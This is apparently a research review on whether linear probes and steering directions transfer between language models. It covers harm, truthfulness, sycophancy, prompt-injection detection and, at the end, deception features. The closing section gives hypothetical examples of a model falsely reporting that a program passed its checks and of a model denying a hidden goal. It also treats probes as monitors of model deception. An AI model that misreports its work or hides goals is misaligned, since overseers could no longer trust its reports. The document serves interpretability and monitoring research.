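These results affect how we should read studies that moved probes without a map. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) trained probes to predict how much each step of a model's moral reasoning drew on five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism. They then swapped probes between Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have the same width. They measured error by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. In Qwen, the error was 0.137 with its own probe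 and 0.182 with Llama's, an increase of 32.5%. In Llama, it rose 47.6%, from 0.123 to 0.182.

The transfer failed completely, although the percentages suggest partial success. A baseline that ignored the hidden states and predicted the average mix of theories for each reasoning step had errors of 0.165 in Qwen and 0.159 in Llama. The transferred probes had larger errors, even at the best of 81 layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of what the probes use is specific to each model. But because they didn't map one model's hidden states onto the other's, their experiment can't distinguish models that represent ethical theories differently from models that represent them the same way but in different coordinates.

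An earlier study of empathy is harder to interpret. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) trained mean-difference probes in three models to detect willingness to set a task aside to help someone in distress. At each model's best layer, the AUROC on 15 held-out pairs of texts was between 0.996 and 1.00. Cadile then tested the probes on 12 responses that one of the models, Phi-3-mini, had written and that people had rated for empathy. The correlation with the ratings was 0.71 for Phi-3's own probe, −0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B's and 0.18 for Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B's.

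Cadile attributes the low figures to model-specific coordinates and suggests aligning them with a map such as Procrustes. However, the three models have hidden states of different widths, so the responses seem to have been scored with a separate probe for each model. If so, different coordinates can't be the cause, and such a map wouldn't help. The probes may have learned different things from the same training texts, or the low figures may be noise. With only 12 responses, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.7.

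### Results from six models

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) has the most thorough test of mapped probes. It covers six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Alpman and Altun tested all 30 ordered pairs of source and target models, fitting a rotation for each pair on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. They used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, and fixed the layer at 60% of each model's depth instead of choosing the layer where transfer worked best.

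They compare each transferred probe with a native one, trained directly on the target model with labels. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, they also calculate how much of the native probe's above-chance performance remains:

share kept = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

These are the results for mean-difference probes on the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models:

| Dataset | What the probe must tell apart | Native | Transferred | Share kept |
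|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Harmful and harmless requests of similar length | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99.5% |
| XSTest | Unsafe requests and safe ones with alarming words | 0.98 | 0.97 | 99% |
| MATH-500 | Hard and easy maths problems | 0.79 | 0.78 | 95% |
| TruthfulQA | True and false answers to questions | 0.87 | 0.82 | 86% |
| Sycophancy prompts | Whether the model will give in to the user's opinion | 0.78 | 0.71 | 74% |

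The harm and truth results also held for the 18 pairs that included Llama or OLMo, where the probes kept 96.5% on XSTest and 87% on TruthfulQA. Alpman and Altun did not test sycophancy on those pairs.

Harmfulness probes transfer between models with little loss. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of safe XSTest prompts, the transferred probes caught 81% of the unsafe ones, compared with 86% for native probes.

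The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks in the table. Native probes trained by logistic regression, which fits the weights to separate the two classes, did better than the native mean-difference probe, and the transferred probe kept only 74% when measured against them. The result also depends on the layer. Halfway through the models, the transferred AUROC for TruthfulQA was 0.67 and the share kept was 59%, while the AUROC for XSTest was still 0.93.

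In one small test, transfer between model families worked much less well. The forum post *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, by a newcomer to the field, moved probes from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B with maps fitted on 10,000 general texts. The moved probes were 64% accurate at detecting toxic text and about 50% accurate, which is chance, at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Between two Llama models, the accuracies were 74% and 67%. These models are smaller than the six above, and the Gemma and Qwen models differ in width, so the post used other linear maps instead of a rotation. It tested only one cross-family pair this way, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

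Even a perfect transfer of a harm probe would save little work. On XSTest, a probe trained directly on the target model matched the transferred probe with four labelled examples. On TruthfulQA, it needed about 21. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available.

### Can a word-based classifier do as well?

A probe that transfers well may still only detect keywords. Alpman and Altun help test this by comparing probes with two classifiers that don't use the models' hidden states. One counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words that occur in few texts. The other uses MiniLM, a small model that turns a text into a single vector that captures some of its meaning as well as its words. Several of the tests involve prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a model follow instructions its user or developer didn't give.

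| Test | Word counts | MiniLM | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections similar to the training examples | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| Prompt injections from another dataset | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| XSTest | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Injections hidden in long documents | 0.84 | – | 0.72 to 0.76 |

When the test prompts resemble the training examples, counting words is enough to score well, so a transferred probe's high score is no evidence of a shared concept. XSTest is much more informative because its safe prompts contain alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process". This covers one half of the test for abstract features, which is to keep the words and change the meaning. On XSTest, word counts did only slightly better than guessing, while the transferred probe did almost as well as a native one. Alpman and Altun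 also wrote 100 harmless prompts with trigger words, with help from an AI system. Word counts wrongly flagged 22% of them, MiniLM flagged 43% and the transferred probe flagged none.

This is good evidence that the harm probes detect more than alarming words. They may still be detecting familiar phrases, because a model trained on a lot of text about programming may represent "kill a process" as a unit. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the word-count classifier, which has information only about the words in its few hundred training prompts, whereas a language model already represents "pistol" and "rifle" similarly before anyone trains a probe. Alpman and Altun report no such comparison for TruthfulQA, so it is less clear whether the truthfulness probes depend on wording.

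Word counts outperformed the probes on 300 documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden injected instructions. The map probably did not cause this, since native probes trained on short prompts also fell to 0.77. Alpman and Altun did not establish the cause. The hidden state at the last token may hold little information about a sentence thousands of tokens earlier, while a word count covers the whole document.

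#### Probes that learn phrasing

Other experiments found that harm probes can depend heavily on wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on text like their training data, and a simple classifier based on single words and short word sequences was usually over 95% accurate too.

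The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests classified 63% to 92% of these edited requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the edited requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had therefore learned to detect the phrasing typical of the harmful datasets. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts as harmful.

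The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A probe can rank unsafe requests above safe ones and still raise many false alarms if its threshold is too low. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold on harmless prompts from another dataset, false alarms on safe XSTest prompts rose to 31% for transferred probes and 27% for native ones. Training data probably matters as well. Wang and colleagues contrasted harmful questions with general instructions, which differ in style as well as harm. The probes that Alpman and Altun tested on XSTest were trained on JBB-Behaviors, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics. If the training data lets a probe succeed by recognising phrasing, a good map between models will transfer that reliance on phrasing too.

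### When the label depends on the model

Two models may differ in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, when given the same prompt, whereas a request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it. Alpman and Altun tested whether sycophancy probes transfer between models, using 600 prompts, based on 32 claims, in which the user states an opinion. They labelled a prompt 1 if the model changed its answer to match that opinion. The average AUROC fell from 0.78 for native mean-difference probes to 0.71 for transferred ones, and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes.

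Part of this loss has nothing to do with hidden states, because the models give in on different prompts. Alpman and Altun examined the prompts on which the user disagreed with both models in a pair. The two models' labels matched 69.8% of the time, but many matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.26, which implies about 59% agreement by chance. A perfect detector of model A's sycophancy would therefore be a poor detector of model B's.

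To separate disagreement about labels from damage done by the map, the researchers also scored A's probe on A's own hidden states but against B's labels. This step involves no map, so any drop must come from the labels. The average AUROCs on the shared prompts were as follows:

| Probe and hidden states | Labels | Mean difference | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probe on A's hidden states | A's | 0.913 | 0.907 |
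| A's probe on A's hidden states | B's | 0.800 | 0.715 |
| A's probe, mapped to B's hidden states | B's | 0.798 | 0.527 |
| B's probe on B's hidden states | B's | 0.913 | 0.907 |

For mean-difference probes, switching to B's labels accounts for 98% of the gap, and the map accounts for almost none of it. For logistic probes, the label switch and the map contribute about equally.

On the full set of 300 test prompts, label disagreement explains only 31% of the gap for the mean difference, and loss of direction explains the other 69%. This set also includes prompts on which the user disagrees with only one of the models or with neither. A good probe for the full set has to detect what the model would have answered on its own, which may be harder to transfer. The conclusion that the map loses nothing therefore applies only to one type of probe on one set of prompts. The estimates are also uncertain,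 because they come from only four models and 32 claims.

Two models can share a concept even when a probe trained on one predicts the other's behaviour less well. Suppose models A and B have the same feature for pressure from the user, but A gives in mainly on medical questions and B mainly on historical ones. A probe trained on A's behaviour learns to combine pressure with medicine, so it ranks B's prompts badly. If the models differed only in how much pressure they could withstand, the AUROC would not fall, because it depends only on the ranking of prompts.

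The breakdown doesn't show that the models share a concept of sycophancy either. On the shared prompts, the mapped probe predicted B's behaviour about as well as A's hidden states did, and A's hidden states contain no information about B. So the probe was probably detecting something about the prompt, such as how doubtful the claim was or how firmly the user stated it. It did not seem to detect anything specific to B's inclination to give in, which is the kind of information a monitor for a model's own deception would need.

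#### Behaviours that transferred well

Bakker and Louizos had more success with labels that depend on the model. They moved probes among six models for most tasks and among four for maths. For each target model, they chose the source probe that had worked best on the other models. The probes kept 99% of above-chance performance when predicting which option a model would choose in a quiz, 85% when predicting whether its response was unsafe, and 88% when predicting whether its solution to a maths problem would be correct.

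These behaviours are easier to predict across models than sycophancy because each label is closely related to a property of the text or to something the models have in common. The quiz probe read the hidden state immediately before the answer, when the model was about to output a particular option, so it may have detected little more than the next token. The safety probe read the response as the model wrote it, so it could classify the text instead of predicting behaviour from the prompt. Correctness in maths depends partly on how hard the problem is, and the same problems tend to be hard for different models.

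Some probes failed to transfer even though the target model contained the relevant information, so a failed transfer is not evidence that the information is missing. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe from the other models predicted correctness in maths with an AUROC of only 0.52, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.79. Truthfulness probes from every other model were near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although its own probe worked well.

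Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, also use shared reference texts. They report that two source models are enough to approximate a behavioural direction that transfers to unseen models. They then steer models with such directions, which is a harder test than detection.

### Why maps that fit better transfer probes worse

Alpman and Altun found that more accurate maps between models transferred probes less well. They compared the Procrustes rotation with more flexible maps, all fitted on the same 600 sentences. They measured accuracy by comparing mapped hidden states with the real ones on sentences left out of the fitting.

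| Map | Fit to neutral text (cosine) | Transferred AUROC over four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation | 0.60 | 0.878 |
| Rotation after equalising the variance of all directions | 0.68 | 0.851 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.846 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.827 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.812 |

More data didn't change the result. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression still fitted better than the rotation, but its probes scored 0.870 against 0.891.

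Ridge regression shows why. It can stretch and shrink the space as well as rotate it, and it minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the penalty λ discourages large weights. As a result, it multiplies each direction in the input by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ² is how much the neutral text varies along that direction. Suppose σ² is 100 for a direction that tracks topic and 1 for one that tracks truthfulness, and λ is 7. The map then keeps 93% of the first direction but only 12.5% of the second. A probe that gave the two equal weight now depends almost entirely on topic. The average error on neutral text barely rises, because truthfulness accounts for only 1% of the variation.

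Ridge regression shrank the strongest quarter of directions to 0.88 of their original size on average, and the weakest quarter to 0.12. The strongest quarter held 97% of the variance in the neutral text, but about 20% of the truthfulness probe and 40% of the maths probe lay outside it. A rotation doesn't shrink weak directions relative to strong ones, so it preserves more of what these probes use. But any map fitted on 600 sentences, including a rotation, covers at most 599 dimensions, and the models' hidden states have at least 2,560.

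Probes face a similar trade-off. A discriminant probe, which logistic regression approximates, adjusts the mean difference for the variation within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states of the two classes and Σ is now the covariance within them. This gives extra weight to directions that vary little, which often improves the native probe. But these directions match less well between models and are harder to estimate. On XSTest, transferred logistic probes scored 0.91, against 0.97 for the mean difference. For a discriminant probe that kept most of this adjustment, Alpman and Altun increased the TruthfulQA training set from 30 to 300 examples. The native AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89, while the transferred AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.62. The probe had improved by learning details that only its own model had.

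Even when a probe transfers well, its direction usually differs from the one a native probe would find. Alpman and Altun compared the two directions after correcting for noise in the probes and for dimensions that the 600 sentences didn't cover. On a scale where 1 means the directions are the same, the results for the mean difference were 0.63 for hh-rlhf, 0.51 for XSTest, 0.37 for TruthfulQA and 0.21 for MATH-500. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two groups, so a successful transfer doesn't require the models to share a single feature.

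Some of the mismatch is specific to each source model. Averaging the mapped directions from several model families brought them closer to the native direction on all four tasks, and recovered 38% to 46% of the performance lost in transfer on XSTest, TruthfulQA and MATH-500.

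## Moving steering directions between models

A transferred probe may detect only something that accompanies the concept, such as the exclamation marks in positive restaurant reviews. Steering is a harder test because adding the direction to the model's hidden state has to change its behaviour as expected. Adding a direction for exclamation marks might produce more of them, but it probably wouldn't make the model judge a restaurant more favourably.

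### Reading a concept and changing it

Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept is often a poor one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied truthfulness, with true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, with positive and negative Yelp reviews. For each concept they built a series of directions

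w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the two classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction like the discriminant probe described earlier, which puts little weight on directions that vary a lot within a class. A very large λ gives the plain mean difference.

Suppose true and false answers differ by 1 unit along each of two directions, but the variance within each class is 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The discriminant probe gives the first direction a hundredth of the weight of the second, which makes sense for detection because the first is noisier. But if the model's answer depends on both directions, steering along the second alone leaves out half of the difference between the classes.

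Directions with a fairly small λ detected truthfulness and sentiment best, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best directions for steering were much closer to the mean difference. The best truthfulness probes changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference steered well even though it barely detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.60). The best sentiment probes steered about as well as the mean difference, but this depended largely on using different texts for probing and steering.

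### Two transfer rules

Probes and steering directions also need different rules for moving between models. Suppose researchers fit one map from A to B and another from B to A:

h_B ≈ M·h_A + b  and  h_A ≈ N·h_B + c

A steering direction δ is a change in a hidden state. When A's hidden state moves from h to h + δ, its image in B moves by

M(h + δ) + b − (Mh + b) = Mδ

The steering direction therefore goes through the forward map, and the constant b cancels.

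A probe w instead turns a hidden state into a score, wᵀh_A. Using it on B means first translating B's hidden state back into A's space:

wᵀ(N·h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀc

The probe's direction in B is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant wᵀc shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and B's second number is ten times A's. The forward map multiplies the second number by 10, and the reverse map divides it by 10. In A, a true statement has the hidden state (3, 1) and a false one has (1, 2), so the probe (1, 1) scores them 4 and 3. In B, their hidden states are (3, 10) and (1, 20). The correct rule turns the probe into (1, 0.1), which again gives 4 and 3. The forward map would turn it into (1, 10), which gives 103 and 201 and ranks the false statement higher.

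Steering, by contrast, requires the forward map. Adding (1, 1) to the false statement in A moves it to (2, 3), which corresponds to (2, 30) in B. The change in B is (1, 10), which is the forward map applied to (1, 1). Adding (1, 0.1) in B instead would barely change the second number.

For a rotation, the transpose of the reverse map equals the forward map, so the two rules give the same vector. Alpman and Altun therefore didn't need to distinguish them for their Procrustes maps. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) had already derived both rules for sparse autoencoders. Encoder directions are used to measure a hidden state, like probes, and decoder directions are added to it, like steering directions.

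Sadeghi and Becker tested moving steering directions with the rule meant for probes, and probes with the rule meant for steering directions. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had 62% of the native steering effect in Llama and 69% in Qwen when moved with the steering rule, but no effect when moved with the probe rule. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17% of their above-chance performance, compared with at least 86% with the probe rule. A failed transfer may therefore reflect the choice of rule more than any difference between the models.

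### Truthfulness and sentiment across three families

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and mean differences between all six ordered pairs of their models. They fitted the maps between models by ridge regression on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia, using a layer about 44% of the way through each model.

A stronger push usually increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared steering directions at strengths that produced the same side effect. They measured the side effect as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push on 200 neutral sentences. For each direction, they estimated the effect on the concept at the strength where this divergence reached a small preset limit.

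For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the margin between the log-likelihood of the true answer and that of the most likely false one. Llama's own mean difference raised this margin by 0.33, making the true answer about 1.4 times as likely relative to the false one. For sentiment, the model read the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones, such as "terrible".

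The table gives the share of the target model's own above-chance probe performance, or of its own steering effect, that remained after the move:

| Source and target | Truthfulness probe | Truthfulness steering | Sentiment probe | Sentiment steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
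| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

In 11 of the 12 cases, the moved directions kept less of the native performance in steering than in probing. On average, they had 58% of the native steering effect for truthfulness and 75% for sentiment.

Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By these rules, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure fell between the two limits. In the two sentiment cases with Qwen as the target, both the probe and the steering direction transferred strongly. In the remaining case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, the probe transferred strongly and the steering direction weakly. The 12 cases come from only three models, so they are far from independent.

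Part of the gap between probing and steering comes from measuring probes by AUROC, which hardly falls near its maximum when the classes move closer together. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 loses a third of the standardised distance between the classes, it still keeps about 84% of its above-chance AUROC. The moved probes kept 65% to 79% of their standardised distance. By this measure, steering kept less than probing in nine cases rather than 11, including all six truthfulness cases.

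The maps may explain some of the remaining loss. They accounted for 48% to 70% of the variance in neutral text, but only 13% to 26% in the truthfulness texts and 23% to 47% in the sentiment texts. Ridge regression also shrinks directions that vary little in neutral text, and steering may depend on those directions. A rotation might preserve more of them, but Sadeghi and Becker tried rotations only for probes. The results therefore show that steering transfers less reliably than probes with these maps, but they don't establish that the models differ more in how a concept can be changed than in how it can be read.

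A moved direction can also work when it differs from the target model's own. The sentiment directions moved into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet they produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker think this is because most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

#### Steering towards "I don't know"

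In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker gave each model 4,000 factual questions and sampled six answers to each. They took the difference in mean activations between questions the model never answered correctly and questions it answered correctly at least once, so the labels depended on the model. Probes moved between models kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance. The researchers then measured how often steering made a model decline to answer questions on which it had previously given inconsistent wrong answers. Directions moved from another model had 30% to 79% of the effect of the model's own direction.

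Some of that effect wasn't specific to the concept. Llama's direction increased abstention in Qwen by 12 percentage points, compared with 30 for Qwen's own direction, but a random direction with the same side effect increased it by 9. Most of the apparent transfer from Llama could therefore have come from disturbing answers that were already unstable. Gemma's direction had a much larger effect, increasing abstention in Qwen by 24 points. This problem is less likely for truthfulness and sentiment, because a random direction should be about as likely to lower those scores as to raise them.

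### Transfers of other behaviours

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data are related by a linear map plus a constant. They fitted such a map on ten million tokens and used it to steer Gemma-2-9B with directions from Gemma-2-2B. The behaviours they steered included writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs, writing in French, and answering multiple-choice questions about the model's inclinations, such as whether it could pursue its goals better in secret.

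Capital letters, dog words and French show up in which tokens a model outputs, so they provide little evidence for shared abstract concepts. The multiple-choice questions are more relevant, but the published measure is weak. For each question, Bello and colleagues compared Gemma-2-9B's preference between the two answers under its own steering vector with its preference under the one moved from another model. The two preferences were highly correlated and differed little on most tasks. But both come from the same model answering the same questions, so they would agree even if neither vector had any effect. Comparing how far each vector shifted the preferences from their unsteered values would avoid this problem.

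Bello and colleagues also added the same constant from the map to every moved vector, although it should cancel for a steering direction. Moving a random vector in the same way would show how much the constant matters, but they compared the moved vectors mainly with native ones.

Their second line of evidence is a linear map from the larger Gemma model's feature directions to the smaller model's, fitted using a dictionary of 16,384 features for each model. They report an error of about 114. If each direction has length 1, as is usual, the smaller model's dictionary has a total size of √16,384 = 128. A fit with 3,584 weights per column would explain 3,584/16,384, or about 22%, of the dictionary's squared size by chance, so the expected error for unrelated dictionaries is 128 × √0.78, or about 113. The reported error is therefore what we would expect without any correspondence between the features.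 This isn't surprising, because they compared the features in their original, arbitrary order. Their random matrices gave larger errors, but that comparison is fair only if those matrices had the same total size.

Chen and colleagues also moved steering directions from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B to change the language of a response. The directions for some languages transferred almost perfectly and others hardly at all, a difference that an average over languages would hide. Even a behaviour as easy to recognise as writing in a particular language doesn't always transfer within one model family.

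Two studies used more flexible maps. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, fitted on the same data they used to derive their steering vectors. Bello and colleagues also report that linear maps plus a constant gave mixed or negative results in that study. Success with such an autoencoder is weaker evidence about what the models already share, because the map can learn to match the relevant contrast during fitting.

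Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, covered many more models, testing 42 ordered pairs among seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, MATCHA, learns which mixture of one model's layers corresponds to each layer of the other, then passes the result through a small nonlinear network. They fitted it on about 1,000 general conversations not chosen for any particular concept. Because the map is nonlinear, the effect of adding a steering direction depends on the hidden state it is added to, so no single matrix can convert the direction from one model to the other.

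MATCHA's steering test covered only refusal. Sudakov and colleagues compared MATCHA with no steering, the target model's own steering vector and other maps between models, but they reported no comparison with random directions. Their transferred probes for hallucination, meaning false answers to trivia questions, reached an average AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the relative sizes of the models. The study therefore adds evidence from many model pairs but on very few concepts. Across these studies, refusal directions often still work when moved to another model.

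### Steering by promoting words

A steering direction can change behaviour without representing an abstract concept. For example, adding the output embedding of "great" to the final hidden state makes the model more likely to write "great". Adding it at an earlier layer can have the same effect. Each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so part of the embedding may remain in the final hidden state.

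One word can change a whole answer. For example, a model that begins with "Unfortunately" will usually go on to refuse or admit that it doesn't know. If two models arrange their output embeddings similarly, a steering direction that promotes such words in one model may also promote them in the other, even if the models share no concept behind the words.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested steering directions built entirely from output embeddings. They asked Gemma-2-2B questions about invented places and people, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The mean difference between questions about invented and real things detected the invented ones perfectly, but steering with it made the model fabricate more answers. They then built a direction by averaging the output embeddings of "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", and subtracting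 the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". Steering with this direction reduced fabricated answers from about 70% to 40%, without making the model refuse any questions about real things.

The researchers built the same kind of direction in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In all three models, the words most aligned with it included "Unfortunately", "There", "Sadly", "It", "I" and "Sorry". Four of these six words were used to build the direction, and only "Sadly" and "Sorry" are new. The researchers still take the overlap between models as a sign of a shared concept, because they say these are not the words they used. The two new words may show little more than that each model gives similar output embeddings to words of regret.

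These word directions also changed behaviour in other families. Galeone and colleagues rotated the direction 15 degrees towards another built from words such as "No" and "cannot", and tested the rotated direction on 15 invented and 15 real items per model. Qwen, which had refused 40% of questions about invented items in an earlier test, now refused 93%. Llama normally refused all of them, but the opposite push made it fabricate answers to 80%. Neither model answered fewer of the real questions correctly. When the push was too strong, Gemma repeated "Paris" and Llama repeated "Tok", the start of "Tokyo". Both cities were on the original word list.

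Galeone and colleagues built each direction from the model's own output embeddings, so they didn't use a map to transfer directions between models. But their experiment shows that similar steering effects in unrelated model families can come from a short list of words. The direction's favoured words also included the Italian "purtroppo" and the French "malheureusement", so a word list could also explain an effect that appears in several languages.

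Output embeddings can also be enough to move a steering direction. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between two models using only their output embeddings for 100,000 tokens. They moved steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The vectors targeted behaviours including sycophancy, survival instinct and corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes to the model's goals). In most cases, the moved vectors had effects similar to those of the larger model's own vectors. They also moved vectors between GPT-2 models to reduce toxic text, again with mostly similar results.

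Some of these vectors clearly promote related words. One vector for preferring immediate rewards was close to "simpler" and "immediate", and the reverse of another was close to "wait" and "delay". This supports the word-promotion explanation but doesn't prove it. Output embeddings point in many directions, so a map fitted on them can also transfer directions that promote no particular word. In the Llama tests, the model had to choose between options that were randomly ordered and labelled "(a)" and "(b)". Promoting "wait" wouldn't directly make the correct letter more likely, so the vector must have affected how the model judged the options.

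### Evidence that steering does more than promote words

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested more directly whether output words explain steering within a model. It steered models towards one software tool instead of another, using four directions of the same size: the mean difference, a random direction, the output embedding of the chosen tool's first token, and the difference between the two tools' output embeddings. The mean difference worked better than both output-embedding directions in a band of earlier layers, but they worked better near the output. In the earlier layers, then, the mean difference must have contained something useful beyond the tool's name.

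Word promotion is a more convincing explanation in layers near the output. For example, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve reasoning and found that the last-layer vector for a maths model was closest to the output embeddings of words such as "To" and "So". The vector may improve answers by making the model more likely to start a worked solution, without representing any of the reasoning that follows.

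The layer tests by Sadeghi and Becker suggest a similar distinction between their two concepts. In Llama, the effect of the mean difference on sentiment rose from 0.30 at layer 10 to 1.14 at layer 28, close to the output, while its effect on truthfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.01. If truthfulness steering mainly promoted a fixed set of words, we would expect it to keep working near the output. The limit on side effects differed between layers, but this probably doesn't explain the decline, because the limit for truthfulness was higher near the output than in the lowest layer tested.

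Sentiment steering transferred better than truthfulness steering, but its score measures the probability of 16 words. A direction that promoted "great" and suppressed "terrible" would score well without representing a favourable opinion. True answers in TruthfulQA vary more in wording, so promoting a fixed list of words should help less. The lower truthfulness figures may be better evidence of a shared concept, although the poor fit of the maps makes it hard to tell how much the models share.

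### Controls for a moved direction

The simplest control is a random direction, if it has the same side effect as the moved one. Researchers should also send random directions through the same map. A map that shrinks weak directions will concentrate even a random input in the directions that matter most in the target model, so the result may steer better than a random vector drawn in the target's own space. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests word-level steering against a second rotation, fitted on deliberately mismatched concepts. This control keeps the general form of the map but removes the correct correspondence. The paper also tests concepts whose word stems don't appear among those used to fit the map.

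Neither control rules out that the moved direction simply makes certain words more likely. To test this, researchers need a direction built only from the target model's output embeddings, such as the average for positive words minus the average for negative ones. If that direction steers as well as the moved one with the same level of side effects, the transfer provides no additional evidence of a shared concept. A stricter test removes the relevant output embeddings from the moved direction and checks whether the remainder still steers. Success would be good evidence of something beyond those words. Failure would be less informative, because a real concept of praise should also make words of praise more likely.

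The score should depend on the meaning of the whole response. For sentiment, people or another model could judge whether a review is favourable, including reviews that praise indirectly, such as "We have already booked again for Friday." For truthfulness, half of the correct answers could begin with "Yes" and half with "No", so that promoting either word would not raise the overall score. Varying the phrasing of each answer would make the test harder to pass by promoting a longer list of words.

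Finally, the models should come from different developers and use different tokenizers and training data. Bello and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all moved steering directions within a single model family, where similar training could explain much of the agreement. Using unrelated families reduces this problem but can't replace a word-only control, because the word directions that Galeone and colleagues tested worked in three families. Sadeghi and Becker combined unrelated families with a fixed side effect and maps fitted on neutral text, but they did not compare their moved truthfulness directions with directions built only from words.

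## Testing whether deception and intent are shared

Directions for truthfulness and sentiment partly transfer between models. Deception is harder to test because researchers use the word for several different things.

### Four things a deception feature may track

A feature that is active on every lie in a dataset could track any of the following:

| What the feature tracks | Example | How researchers label it |
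|---|---|---|
| False statements | "Lyon is the capital of France", whoever writes it | Check the statement against known facts |
| Talk about lying | A news report on a perjury trial | Read the text |
| Instructed role-play | A user asks the model to play a con artist, and it does | Record the instruction and check the reply |
| Misleading someone for a goal | A model falsely reports that a program passed its checks so that the user will stop looking | Establish what the model believes and why it wrote the report |

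Most deception datasets mix false statements, talk of lying, and role-play. All three are present when a researcher tells a model to play a liar and it gives the wrong capital of France. A feature that tracks any one of them would score well, even if the model has no goal of its own.

Many recent studies try to detect something between a false statement and intent. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation clearly states it, the model gives that answer when nothing pushes it towards another, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Anyone can use the transcript to label a reply that contradicts a fact stated earlier in the conversation, and that label holds for every model, but the label for a reply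 that denies having a hidden goal depends on whether that particular model has one.

In Liars' Bench, a dataset of model replies described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. The dataset also includes replies in which a model denies knowing an answer after the user states a harmful purpose. The labels cover only false statements and don't record why the model made them.

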